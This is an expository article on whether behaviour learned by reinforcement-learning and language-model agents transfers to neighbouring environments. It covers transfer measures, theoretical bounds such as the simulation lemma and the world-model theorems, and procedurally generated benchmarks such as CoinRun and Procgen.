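# Whether behaviour learned in one regime transfers to neighbouring regimes in learning agents

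## What transfer between regimes means and how it is measured

In machine learning, transfer is the reuse of what an agent learned under one set of conditions after the conditions change. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model that can use a web browser. Nobody can train an agent under every condition it will meet, so it matters how much of its skill carries over to new ones. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually train language-model agents in a few environments and then deploy them in a much wider range, most of them unseen in training.

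In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles carried the skill over only partly to other shapes. They concluded that practice on one task probably improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements. This leaves open what counts as a shared element.

### Agents, policies and regimes

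Most of the agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning (RL): the agent receives a numerical reward for how things turn out, and nobody shows it the right action. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of a program that learns a game from wins and losses alone. The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists mainly of

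- a set of states *S*, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* (also known as the dynamics);
- a reward function *R*, which attaches a number to what happens.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Often the agent sees only part of the state, e.g. a camera image, so the model also needs an observation function, and the best policy may need a memory.

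The same terms apply to language-model agents. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the whole exchange so far and the action as the model's next message, including its reasoning and its command to the environment. The policy is the language model. RL post-training means reinforcement learning on a model already trained on a large body of text.

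A regime is a set of conditions (dynamics, observations, rewards, interface) under which one way of acting works. A neighbouring regime differs from the training regime in one or a few stated respects and is otherwise the same. The differences need to be stated because two tasks that look alike to a person may differ in exactly the respect that an agent relied on.

### How a neighbouring regime can differ

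Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the differences by the part of the MDP that changes. They hold the set of actions fixed, while Taylor and Stone allow it to change too. Taylor and Stone illustrate each kind of change with "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill. The table lists Taylor and Stone's examples beside examples for a human driver, and shows how many of the 55 test environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey include each kind of change.

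| What changes | A driver's version | Mountain-car version | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (layout, starting point) | An unfamiliar city | The car starts elsewhere on the hill | 42 |
| Dynamics | Ice on the road | A stronger motor | 19 |
| Observations | Fog | The agent receives only its velocity | 29 |
| Rewards | A new destination | Reward depends on distance from the goal | 20 |
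| Action interface | A manual gearbox | The "neutral" action disappears | Not counted |

Kirk and colleagues found one environment that varies only the dynamics and none that varies only the reward. Such environments are rare because rearranging or repainting a simulated world is easier than building one with adjustable physics, and a new reward also requires a way to tell the agent what it should now do. The benchmarks of that period therefore offer much more evidence about new levels and appearances than about new physics or goals.

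The distance between regimes matters as well as the kind of difference between them. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents on simulated bodies whose mass and damping were half or one and a half times the usual values. He then tested them at the usual values, which requires interpolating between the training values, and at double the usual values, which requires extrapolating beyond them. An intermediate case is a new combination of values that each appeared in training.

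A small change to a task can reverse what the agent should do. Taylor and Stone describe a corridor with a junction, with one room to the north and another to the south. In the first task, the agent collects reward for as long as it stays in the north room. In the second, the reward is in the south room. The tasks are otherwise identical, and their best policies differ only at the junction. An agent that keeps its old policy in the second task goes north every time and earns nothing, whereas an agent that chose at random would find the reward about half the time.

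### The measures

Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance in the new regime before any training there. Taylor and Stone call the improvement over an untrained agent's starting performance "jumpstart". Under the definition of zero-shot transfer that Kirk and colleagues use, the agent may not train on data from the new regime beforehand, but an agent with a memory may still adjust within a single episode (one run of the task from start to finish), for example by noticing the ice and slowing down.

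Fine-tuning transfer is performance after a stated, limited amount of further training in the new regime. It means little unless compared with a control, a fresh agent that gets only this limited training. If the fresh agent does equally well, the earlier training did not help.

The generalisation gap is a subtraction:

GenGap(π) = (expected return of π in training situations) − (expected return of π in unseen situations)

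Strictly, the unseen situations should be of the same kind as the training ones, such as new program-generated levels of the same game. A small gap between training and test scores does not necessarily mean that a policy transfers well. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, because it performs equally badly in both sets of situations. The size of the gap may also be meaningless if the two sets give rewards on different scales. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it.

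Expert-normalised scores adjust for differences in difficulty and scale. The experimenter trains a separate agent, called a native expert, in the target regime and reports the transferred agent's score as a percentage of the expert's. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, did this for 72 versions of three Atari games, training each expert for 200 million steps. A native expert may be far from optimal, so scores can exceed 100%. In some timed versions of the brick-breaking game Breakout, agents trained only on the ordinary game beat the native experts.

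Negative transfer means doing worse in the new regime than an agent without the earlier training, as in the corridor.

Other measures follow the whole course of learning in the new regime. Taylor and Stone list the final level of performance, the total reward earned during learning, the ratio of total rewards with and without transfer, and the time to reach a set threshold. They consider none of these sufficient. The ratio, for instance, divides the extra reward from transfer by the reward without it, so totals of 1,000 with transfer and 500 without give a ratio of 1.0. Adding 500 to both totals lowers the ratio to 0.5, even though neither agent behaves differently. Experimenters must also choose whether to count the time spent on the first task. An agent that looks efficient when that time is ignored can look wasteful when it is counted.

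### A worked example

Suppose that an agent learns to run the lift in a busy office, and that its score is the percentage of passengers it delivers within a minute. It reaches 90. Its owners then try it, without further training, in two other buildings. One is an identical office with a slower motor. The other is a block of flats with the same lift, where few people ride and most of them start from the upper floors. The agent scores 60 in both. (All the numbers are invented.)

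| | Slow-motor office | Block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred agent | 60 | 60 |
| Drop from the training score of 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Untrained agent | 20 | 58 |
| Native expert | 64 | 95 |
| Percentage of the expert's score | 94% | 63% |
| Share of the distance from untrained to expert | 91% | 5% |

The agent's performance drops equally in both places, but in the slow office nearly the whole drop comes from the motor. Even a native expert, an agent that had trained there all along, would manage only 64. Without that baseline, the owners would attribute the drop to the agent.

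The expert alone is not enough, though. In the block of flats the agent reaches 63% of the expert's score, which looks respectable until one sees that an untrained agent, pressing buttons at random, gets 58. The building is so quiet that almost anything works. The last row of the table uses both baselines:

(agent − untrained) / (expert − untrained)

The transferred agent scores 5% on this scale. It learned to send the empty lift to the ground floor, which works well in an office in the morning but is almost useless in a building where people start at the top.

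If the agent then trains for one day in the block of flats, its score might rise to 90, while a fresh agent reaches 70 after the same training. The first agent's fine-tuning transfer would then be large, even though its zero-shot transfer was almost nil. If the fresh agent had reached 95 instead, the first agent's 90 would have shown negative transfer.

Experiments on real agents need the same control. Rusu and colleagues took agents that had learned the basic Atari games and trained them for another 10 million steps in each variant, a twentieth of the native experts' training. In most cases, these agents beat both their own zero-shot scores and fresh agents trained for the same 10 million steps. But in variants of Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across traffic, the fresh agents also reached a significant level. Without that comparison, skill that an agent can learn from scratch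 in the same time would have been attributed to the earlier training.

A pretrained language model is already competent at many things before anyone trains it as an agent, so the lower baseline must be chosen carefully. Xi and colleagues use the model before RL post-training. They report the gain over this baseline separately for held-in environments, where the agent trained, and held-out environments, where it did not. A negative held-out gain means that training made the model worse in those environments, even if its absolute score there is still decent.

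### What a failed transfer can mean

A low score in a neighbouring regime shows that the agent failed there, but not what it had learned. There are at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

The competence may never have been general. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that identifies the right one. If it trains in a limited set of zoos, it can learn to read their maps perfectly. Map reading then beats peeking in every training zoo, so the robot learns to rely on the map. But if it reads the maps of new zoos correctly less than 95% of the time, peeking would work better there, and the robot's perfect training scores can't reveal this. The lift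 agent's preference for the ground floor is a simpler case of the same problem. It is a shortcut, meaning a cue or habit that predicts success in training but not in the neighbouring regime.

An agent may also have a competence it does not use. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the agent does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. For language models, the obstacle can be as trivial as the answer format. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the form the test requires. Yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions may reveal the relevant competence, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*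 (2026). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

An agent's defenders can explain away any failure by claiming that the agent has the competence but didn't show it. That claim is credible when someone elicits the competence in another way, such as by rewording the instruction or by fine-tuning the agent too little to have taught it the skill. However, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* notes that people who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to doubt successes, and hardly ever to question failures.

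Finally, the new regime may require something that the agent could not have learned in the old one. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, consider simulated robots that observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. If gravity changes, no single observation reveals the change, but the best action depends on it. A policy that uses only the current observation therefore cannot be optimal under both strong and weak gravity. Irpan and Song conclude that tests should be designed so that a single policy can be optimal in all the training and test environments. A test can meet this rule by giving the agent the value of gravity, or a record of its recent actions and their results from which it can infer gravity. If a test breaks the rule, some loss of performance is unavoidable, and it would be unfair to blame that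 loss on the training.

Baselines only partly separate these explanations. If a native expert of the same design also does badly, the regime itself is hard or lacks something the agent needs. If the transferred agent recovers much faster than a fresh one learns, something useful carried over, but not necessarily the skill in question. Taylor and Stone distinguish two possible benefits of earlier training. It may lead the agent to good states sooner, or it may leave behind internal representations that speed up learning. A Freeway agent that masters a new variant faster than a fresh one may have kept some knowledge of how to cross a road, or only the ability to recognise cars.

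### Two senses of probing

Studying transfer beyond scores usually involves "probing", a word researchers use for two different activities. Rusu and colleagues use it to mean testing how an agent behaves under altered conditions. The most informative version is the one-condition test, which changes a single feature of the task and compares results before and after.

The other method is to read the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear readout trained to predict some quantity, such as the speed of an oncoming car, from those activations. A behavioural test can show that an agent gets run over when the traffic speeds up, but not whether it had registered the speed. A probe can show that the speed is recoverable from the activations, though the policy may not use it. An agent that gets run over despite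 an accurate readout is a candidate for "present but unused", but the probe has found only information about speed, which doesn't show that the agent knows how to cross.

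## What theory says about when a policy survives a change of environment

Some theorists measure how far two environments differ and work out how much performance a policy can lose in moving from one to the other. Others start with an agent that copes with many changes of environment and work out what it must have learned.

### How much a fixed policy can lose

The basic result is the simulation lemma. Take one policy and run it, unaltered, in two environments that share their states and actions. Each run lasts *H* steps and earns a total reward between 0 and 1. Whatever the state and action, the two environments' rewards differ by at most *x*, and their probabilities for the next state differ by at most *y*. (The measure for *y* is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of next states.) The policy's expected total reward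 then differs between the environments by at most

*H*(*x* + *y*)

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove this version in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*. It holds because the two runs diverge with probability at most *y* at each step, so the chance that they diverge at some point in *H* steps is at most *Hy*. Runs that never diverge visit the same states and their rewards differ by at most *x* per step, while runs that diverge can differ by the entire reward, which is 1.

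Suppose the rewards are identical and *y* is 0.001. The policy can lose at most 0.05 over 50 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because no policy could lose more than that.

Part of the trouble is that adding 0.001 a thousand times counts some runs as parting more than once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks the runs that are still together, of which at least a fraction (1 − *y*) stay together at each step. After 1,000 steps, at least 0.999^1000, or 37%, of all runs have never parted. The policy therefore keeps at least 37% of its reward even if all of it arrives at the end. If the reward arrives evenly, the loss is at most 37%, because runs that part late have already collected most of their reward. The table gives the largest possible loss for *y* = 0.001, as a share of the maximum reward.

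| Steps | Simulation lemma | Sharper bound, reward at the end | Sharper bound, reward spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (no information) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 3.00 (no information) | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Lobel and Parr's bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because they give a pair of environments that reaches it. In the first, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward at every step. In the second, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The risk is therefore greatest in long tasks with irreversible mistakes. An agent that can recover from a mistake will usually lose much less.

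The lemma compares the same policy's performance in the two environments. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the training environment falls short of the best policy in the new one by at most twice the lemma's bound. In the 50-step example, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

These guarantees are weaker in practice than they look, because *y* is a crude measure. In the mountain-car task, a slightly stronger motor moves the car to a slightly different position at every step. Total variation distance depends only on whether the outcomes coincide, not on how close they are, so *y* takes its maximum value of 1, as it would for a much stronger motor. The bound is then useless, even though the old policy may still work well. Also, *x* and *y* are maxima over all states, so a change in a room that the agent never enters affects them as much as the same change in a room it uses.

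### When a shared policy exists but training cannot find it

The lemma is about a policy that somebody already has. Malik and colleagues mainly study a harder problem, in which an agent trains in members of a family of similar environments and must find a policy that does well across the family, without an astronomical amount of experience. They define two degrees of similarity. Weak Proximity requires that

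- the environments share their states and actions, and their rewards and next-state probabilities differ by at most *x* and *y*;
- a single policy comes within a small amount α of the best possible total reward in every environment, starting from the common starting state.

Strong Proximity has the same first condition but a stricter second one. The shared policy must be nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never reach on its own.

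Under Weak Proximity, the environments are almost the same and one policy is good in all of them. Malik and colleagues prove that finding such a policy can still take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if each environment is easy to learn on its own.

The proof uses a family of mazes. Each maze is a sequence of *H* forks, with a left and a right turn at every fork. Halfway down, the forks have divided the maze into a huge number of regions, each containing one rewarded route. Within a maze, the rewarded route follows the same turns in every region except one, and those turns are different in every maze. The exceptional region and its rewarded route are the same in all the mazes.

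An agent can easily solve a single maze. It enters any district, tries the first few turnings until it finds the start of the rewarded trail, and follows the trail to the end. But this route is specific to that maze, and its average reward across the family is at most 2/*H*, which is 0.02 in a maze of 100 forks. The route through the exceptional district earns a reward of 1 in every maze, but nothing distinguishes that district from the others, and with 100 forks there are 2^49 districts, about 560 trillion. Even being able to jump straight to any fork and test it does not help the agent.

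The mazes differ very little by the lemma's measure. Their forks lead to the same places, and the reward for any single turn differs by a few hundredths. The same obstacle appears if the rewards agree and the transitions differ slightly, or if the goal is only to use the agent's training to learn new mazes faster. Malik and colleagues point out that the change is abrupt. When *x* and *y* are far below 1/*H*, the simulation lemma guarantees that any policy that is good in one environment is good in the rest. Once either is of the order of 1/*H*, generalisation is infeasible in the worst case. They conclude that step-by-step closeness is the wrong measure of similarity for generalisation.

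Strong Proximity excludes the mazes because the best turn at a fork inside an ordinary district depends on which maze it is, so no single policy is best from there in all of them. Malik and colleagues show that an agent can find a good policy efficiently under this condition, but only if all the environments share the same deterministic transitions, so that an action always leads to the same place and only the rewards vary, by any amount. Their method builds the policy one step at a time. It samples environments, tries each action in each one, estimates how much reward a good policy could still collect from the resulting state, and keeps the action with the best average.

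"Efficiently" here means, in the technical sense, that the resources required do not grow exponentially. With 50 steps, two actions and a target within 0.1 of the best score at 95% confidence, Malik and colleagues' formula calls for about two million sampled environments at each step. The guarantee also weakens by 3α*H*, so a shared policy that falls 0.01 short of the best would add 1.5 to the permitted error over 50 steps, which is more than the whole reward. Malik and colleagues themselves call this a toy setting. The contrast between the two conditions is the useful part, because it shows that when a policy is good only from the start, an agent that strays from its path learns nothing from the other environments about what to do next.

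### What limited training leaves open

Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to illustrate a difficulty with transfer that remains even when an agent masters every training situation. The agent sees a picture of a garment and has to name its category, out of ten. It loses a point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing until it gets the right one, which ends the episode.

A standard reinforcement-learning method learns one fixed answer for each picture, because no other strategy does better on the training pictures. When it gets a new picture wrong, it therefore keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two modified versions. One guesses at random after its first mistake and needs ten further guesses on average. The other moves to its next most likely answer after each mistake and needs at most nine. All three do equally well in training, but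 the two modified agents do better on new pictures.

Many rules for sorting pictures into categories agree on the training set but disagree elsewhere, and the agent cannot tell from training which one is true. The true rule is therefore a hidden fact about its environment, even though each picture contains everything needed to determine its category. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

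Ghosh and colleagues formalise the idea with the epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Each episode begins with a random draw from all the environments that fit the training evidence, weighted by their plausibility, and the agent has to act without knowing which one was drawn. They prove that a policy's score in this construction equals its expected score at test time, provided that the initial weights are right. The best policy for new situations may therefore hedge, gather information or remember its failed attempts. Even if these habits are useful in new situations, ordinary reinforcement learning does not select for them when they are worthless in training.

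Irpan and Song's robots could not observe gravity, and a better test could supply that missing quantity. In the guessing game no observation is missing, so the remedy has to be more varied training or an agent that allows for its own uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues took the second approach by training an ensemble of policies, which raised test scores on several games with program-generated levels.

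In *When is Transfer Learning Possible?*, Phan, Brantley and colleagues (2024) address the more general question of what has to stay the same for learning to carry over. They describe the world with a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Each environment fills in the numbers in these equations from restricted sets. When a robot that learned to walk on Earth goes to Mars, for example, the gravity constant changes but most other numbers stay the same. The learner doesn't know all the restrictions at first. Transfer means discovering them from earlier environments, so that fewer possibilities remain in the next one. If only one remains, the learner can act zero-shot, without further training, and if a few remain, a little more training will identify the right one.

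One of their examples shows how this can go wrong when the underlying rule never changes. The true rule is *a* + *b*, but in the first environment *b* always happens to be twice *a*, so the formula 2*a* + 0.5*b* also gives the right answer every time. In the second environment *a* and *b* vary freely, and for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 the formula gives 2 instead of 1. Like the zookeeper, the learner had found a rule that fitted everything it had seen.

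Phan and colleagues use their framework to show that, contrary to a common belief, changing only a few of the world's mechanisms between environments is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. To judge whether behaviour will transfer between neighbouring regimes, we therefore need to know which differences matter, not just how many there are. They also give an example in which freezing a layer of a network, a common way of preserving earlier learning, makes transfer worse, while freezing a more carefully chosen set of parameters makes it succeed.

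### What an agent must know to cope with changed conditions

The converse results begin with *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). A ferry operator might cancel crossings when the barometer falls. Low readings and storms occur together, but the records alone don't show which causes the other. Not knowing the causal direction makes no difference to the operator's decisions until somebody tampers with the barometer. An operator who knows that the weather moves the needle will then ignore the reading, while one who knows only the correlation will cancel a crossing on a fine day.

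Richens and Everitt prove a general version. The shifts they consider are interventions on single variables, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of these. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under all of these shifts, then, apart from finely tuned exceptions, anyone who can observe its policy under each shift can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The observer varies the mixture and calculates the strengths of the causal links from the points where the agent's decision changes. When the agent's regret (the shortfall from the best achievable score) is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it, and an optimal agent's policy yields the exact model. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under the shifts.

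The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred and that its decision does not affect the environment, just as the ferry operator's decision does not affect the weather. The second assumption excludes most tasks in this field, including every game in which a move changes the board. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential tasks in which actions affect the environment.

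### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. A goal in their sense is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if it achieves every goal up to that depth with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees it completely. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 says that the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

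√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof derives this estimate from the agent's choices between either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on half of a robot's pushes. An experimenter asks the robot either to wave first and then have the door open on at most *k* of 50 pushes, or to nod first and then have it open on more than *k*. The robot's first gesture shows which option it has chosen. It should nod when *k* is 0, since the door will almost certainly open at least once, and wave when *k* is 50. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and notes where the robot switches from nodding to waving.

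For this door, a perfect robot switches at 25, and 25/50 is the correct probability. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch there. At *k* = 24, nodding succeeds with probability 0.556 and waving with probability 0.444. Waving would exceed the permitted failure rate because 0.444 is less than nine-tenths of 0.556. The experimenter can therefore learn how the door behaves without the robot ever touching it.

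The bound is looser because it must also cover less convenient cases. A goal of fifty pushes has depth 101, because each push takes two subgoals and the opening gesture adds one. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. A goal of five pushes has depth 11, and the error may reach about 0.24. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

The theorem does not require the robot to know much about rare events. If the door opens on one push in a hundred, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of the door opening. The robot could therefore treat the door as permanently shut and still stay within that error. This is a serious gap for transfer, because an event that is rare in one regime may be common in a neighbouring one.

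Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. We can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate target, and that ranking is compatible with any value of *P*. For example, if all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the effect's probability. Good performance on one-step tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent has a world model.

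Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, and at depth 50 the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, so the experiment shows that the method can retrieve a model known to be there, not that an agent built without one would acquire it.

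The theorem also concerns only what an observer can compute from the policy. It does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan, or that its network contains one in a recognisable form. Experimenters study the second question by reading the network's activations.

The two converse theorems support different conclusions about transfer. The theorem about goals covers neighbouring regimes where the reward changes but the dynamics stay the same. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge, because the transition probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent could therefore be excellent at every goal in its own environment and still be unprepared for an intervention on that environment.

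Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem about goals to agents that see only part of the state or act at random. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. In the either-or goals, the probabilities of the two options add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin between waving and nodding succeeds half the time whatever the door's odds. That is always at least half of the best possible score, so the robot can stay within a failure rate of one half without learning the odds. Below that threshold, an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, though the estimate becomes less precise. For the sticky door at depth 101, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. He also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

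### When the agent must work out where it is

In the theorems so far, the agent knows its environment or at least which shift has occurred. Real agents often have to infer this from what they have observed. A driver, for example, may have to infer from a skid a minute earlier that the road is icy.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent must keep the relevant information in memory. Suppose that any good policy passes through the same state in two environments, such as the same bend at the same speed, but the right action there is different in each. Then an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches the bend. The agent chooses its action from its current memory and goal, so if its memories were the same, it would act the same way in both environments and be wrong in at least one.

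They also calculate how different the agent's memories must be in the two environments. Suppose that a good policy always reaches the bend, that discounting of later rewards is negligible, and that a wrong action there lowers the agent's total reward by at least 0.5. If the agent's overall shortfall is at most 0.05 in each environment, it can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each. The total variation distance between its two distributions of memories must then be at least 0.8, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Irpan and Song recommended letting an agent see a record of its recent actions when gravity varies. This theorem shows that an agent needs some such record whenever the difference between environments affects what it should do.

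This requirement is modest, though, because the driver's memory might contain only "brake early". To recover more, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra goals, chosen to test what happens one step ahead. One could then approximately decode the local dynamics from the memory. But there is no reason to make this assumption about an agent that has only ever needed to tell ice from dry road.

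### What success in a few regimes implies

The converse theorems assume very broad competence, and their conclusions depend mostly on that assumption. We can infer the door's odds from the robot's answers because it answers well for every value of *k*. If it faces only the question with *k* = 24, and nods, we learn only that the door opens on at least slightly under half of all pushes, so the true figure could be 50% or 100%. Similarly, an agent that succeeds in three neighbouring regimes may have a model of its environment or a habit that happens to suit all three, and neither theorem gives a reason to prefer the first explanation.

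The theorems are more useful in reverse. If an experimenter extracts a model from an agent and the model's error exceeds the bound, then the agent must fail at some of the goals more often than the assumed rate, even if it has passed every test so far.

The pessimistic results need equal care. Malik and colleagues gave their states descriptions that carry no hint of where the rewards are, so nothing an agent learned in one district could guide it to the exceptional one. Most real environments contain many hints, such as signs on roads or the similar-looking places where games tend to put prizes. The exponential lower bound shows that similarity and a shared good policy are not enough to guarantee success, but it does not estimate how often agents fail in environments that were not designed to make them fail.

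## Experiments that vary how many situations an agent trains on

Malik and colleagues designed their mazes to make any learner fail. To test agents in more ordinary environments, researchers use a program to generate thousands of levels of one game. They train an agent on some of the levels, test it on others without further training, and repeat the experiment with larger training sets. They can then plot the generalisation gap against the number of training levels.

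The program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the experimenter can generate as many levels as needed and knows exactly which ones the agent has seen. The rules, controls and goal are the same in every level.

### Memorised mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes, at three levels of difficulty. Agents earned a reward for collecting some objects and a penalty for collecting others. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every case, but their results on unseen mazes varied widely. Agents trained on 10 mazes did badly at every difficulty, and test rewards rose with the number of training mazes.

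An agent that meets the same training mazes again and again can earn the maximum training reward without any general skill, by learning to recognise each maze and repeat the moves that worked there. This earns as much as learning to tell good objects from bad ones, so the training reward does not favour the general skill.

To test how much agents could memorise, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of each object's reward in each training maze with some probability, and kept those reversals fixed whenever the maze reappeared. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance carries no information about its value, so an agent can do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still earned close to the maximum reward. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, agents earned a clearly positive reward in training, whereas an untrained agent would earn a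 negative reward on average.

Many researchers at the time tested game-playing agents on the same game they had trained on and added some randomness, such as a random starting position or an occasional repeat of the previous action. Zhang and colleagues found that this randomness did not reliably prevent memorisation, or even detect it.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. They trained agents for 256 million steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and gave another set of agents a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a basic image-processing network and by a deeper one.

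| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new one every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of them but only two-thirds of unseen levels. This gap of 33 percentage points almost disappears by 16,000 training levels, and it closes sooner for the deeper network.

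The number of training levels an agent needs to perform as well on new levels depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to remember where it has been, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many scattered coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The fall would be expected if memorising becomes harder with more levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to an implicit curriculum, in which a larger set of levels makes the agent more likely to learn skills that also help it on other training levels.

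They also tried several remedies on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Standard techniques against overfitting helped, including covering random patches of the image. Adding randomness helped more, whether by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by rewarding it for varying its choices. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, since randomness can narrow the gap between training and test performance without closing it.

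*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to 16 games, known as Procgen. With training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only when they succeeded, much as in older video games. They became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

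Testing every training-set size for each comparison would take a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with a single size, 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins. Most published Procgen scores therefore come from a setting that is meant to be difficult for agents.

### A bound on the gap

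If memorising individual levels causes the gap, the gap should depend on how closely an agent's behaviour is tied to the level it is in. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, use a bound of this kind from earlier work by Bertrán and colleagues:

GenGap(π) ≤ √( 2*D*² × *I*(*L*; π) / |*L*| )

Here |*L*| is the number of training levels, and *D* is a constant at least twice as large as any expected return. *I*(*L*; π) is the mutual information between the level and the policy, which measures how much the agent's actions reveal about which training level it is in.

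Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, so *D* is 2. If the agent's actions identify exactly which of 200 equally common levels it is in, the mutual information is ln 200, or 5.3, and the upper limit on the gap is 0.46. With 10,000 levels the limit falls to 0.09, even if the actions still identify the level. If the actions reveal nothing about the level, the limit is zero for any number of levels. Adding levels or making the policy less specific to each one therefore lowers the limit.

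Mutual information is hard to estimate from actions, so Garcin and colleagues estimated it from the network's internal activations, which gives an upper limit. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. A linear probe on the activations identified the current level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and ways of choosing levels, the mutual information correlated with the size of the generalisation gap, with a coefficient of 0.6.

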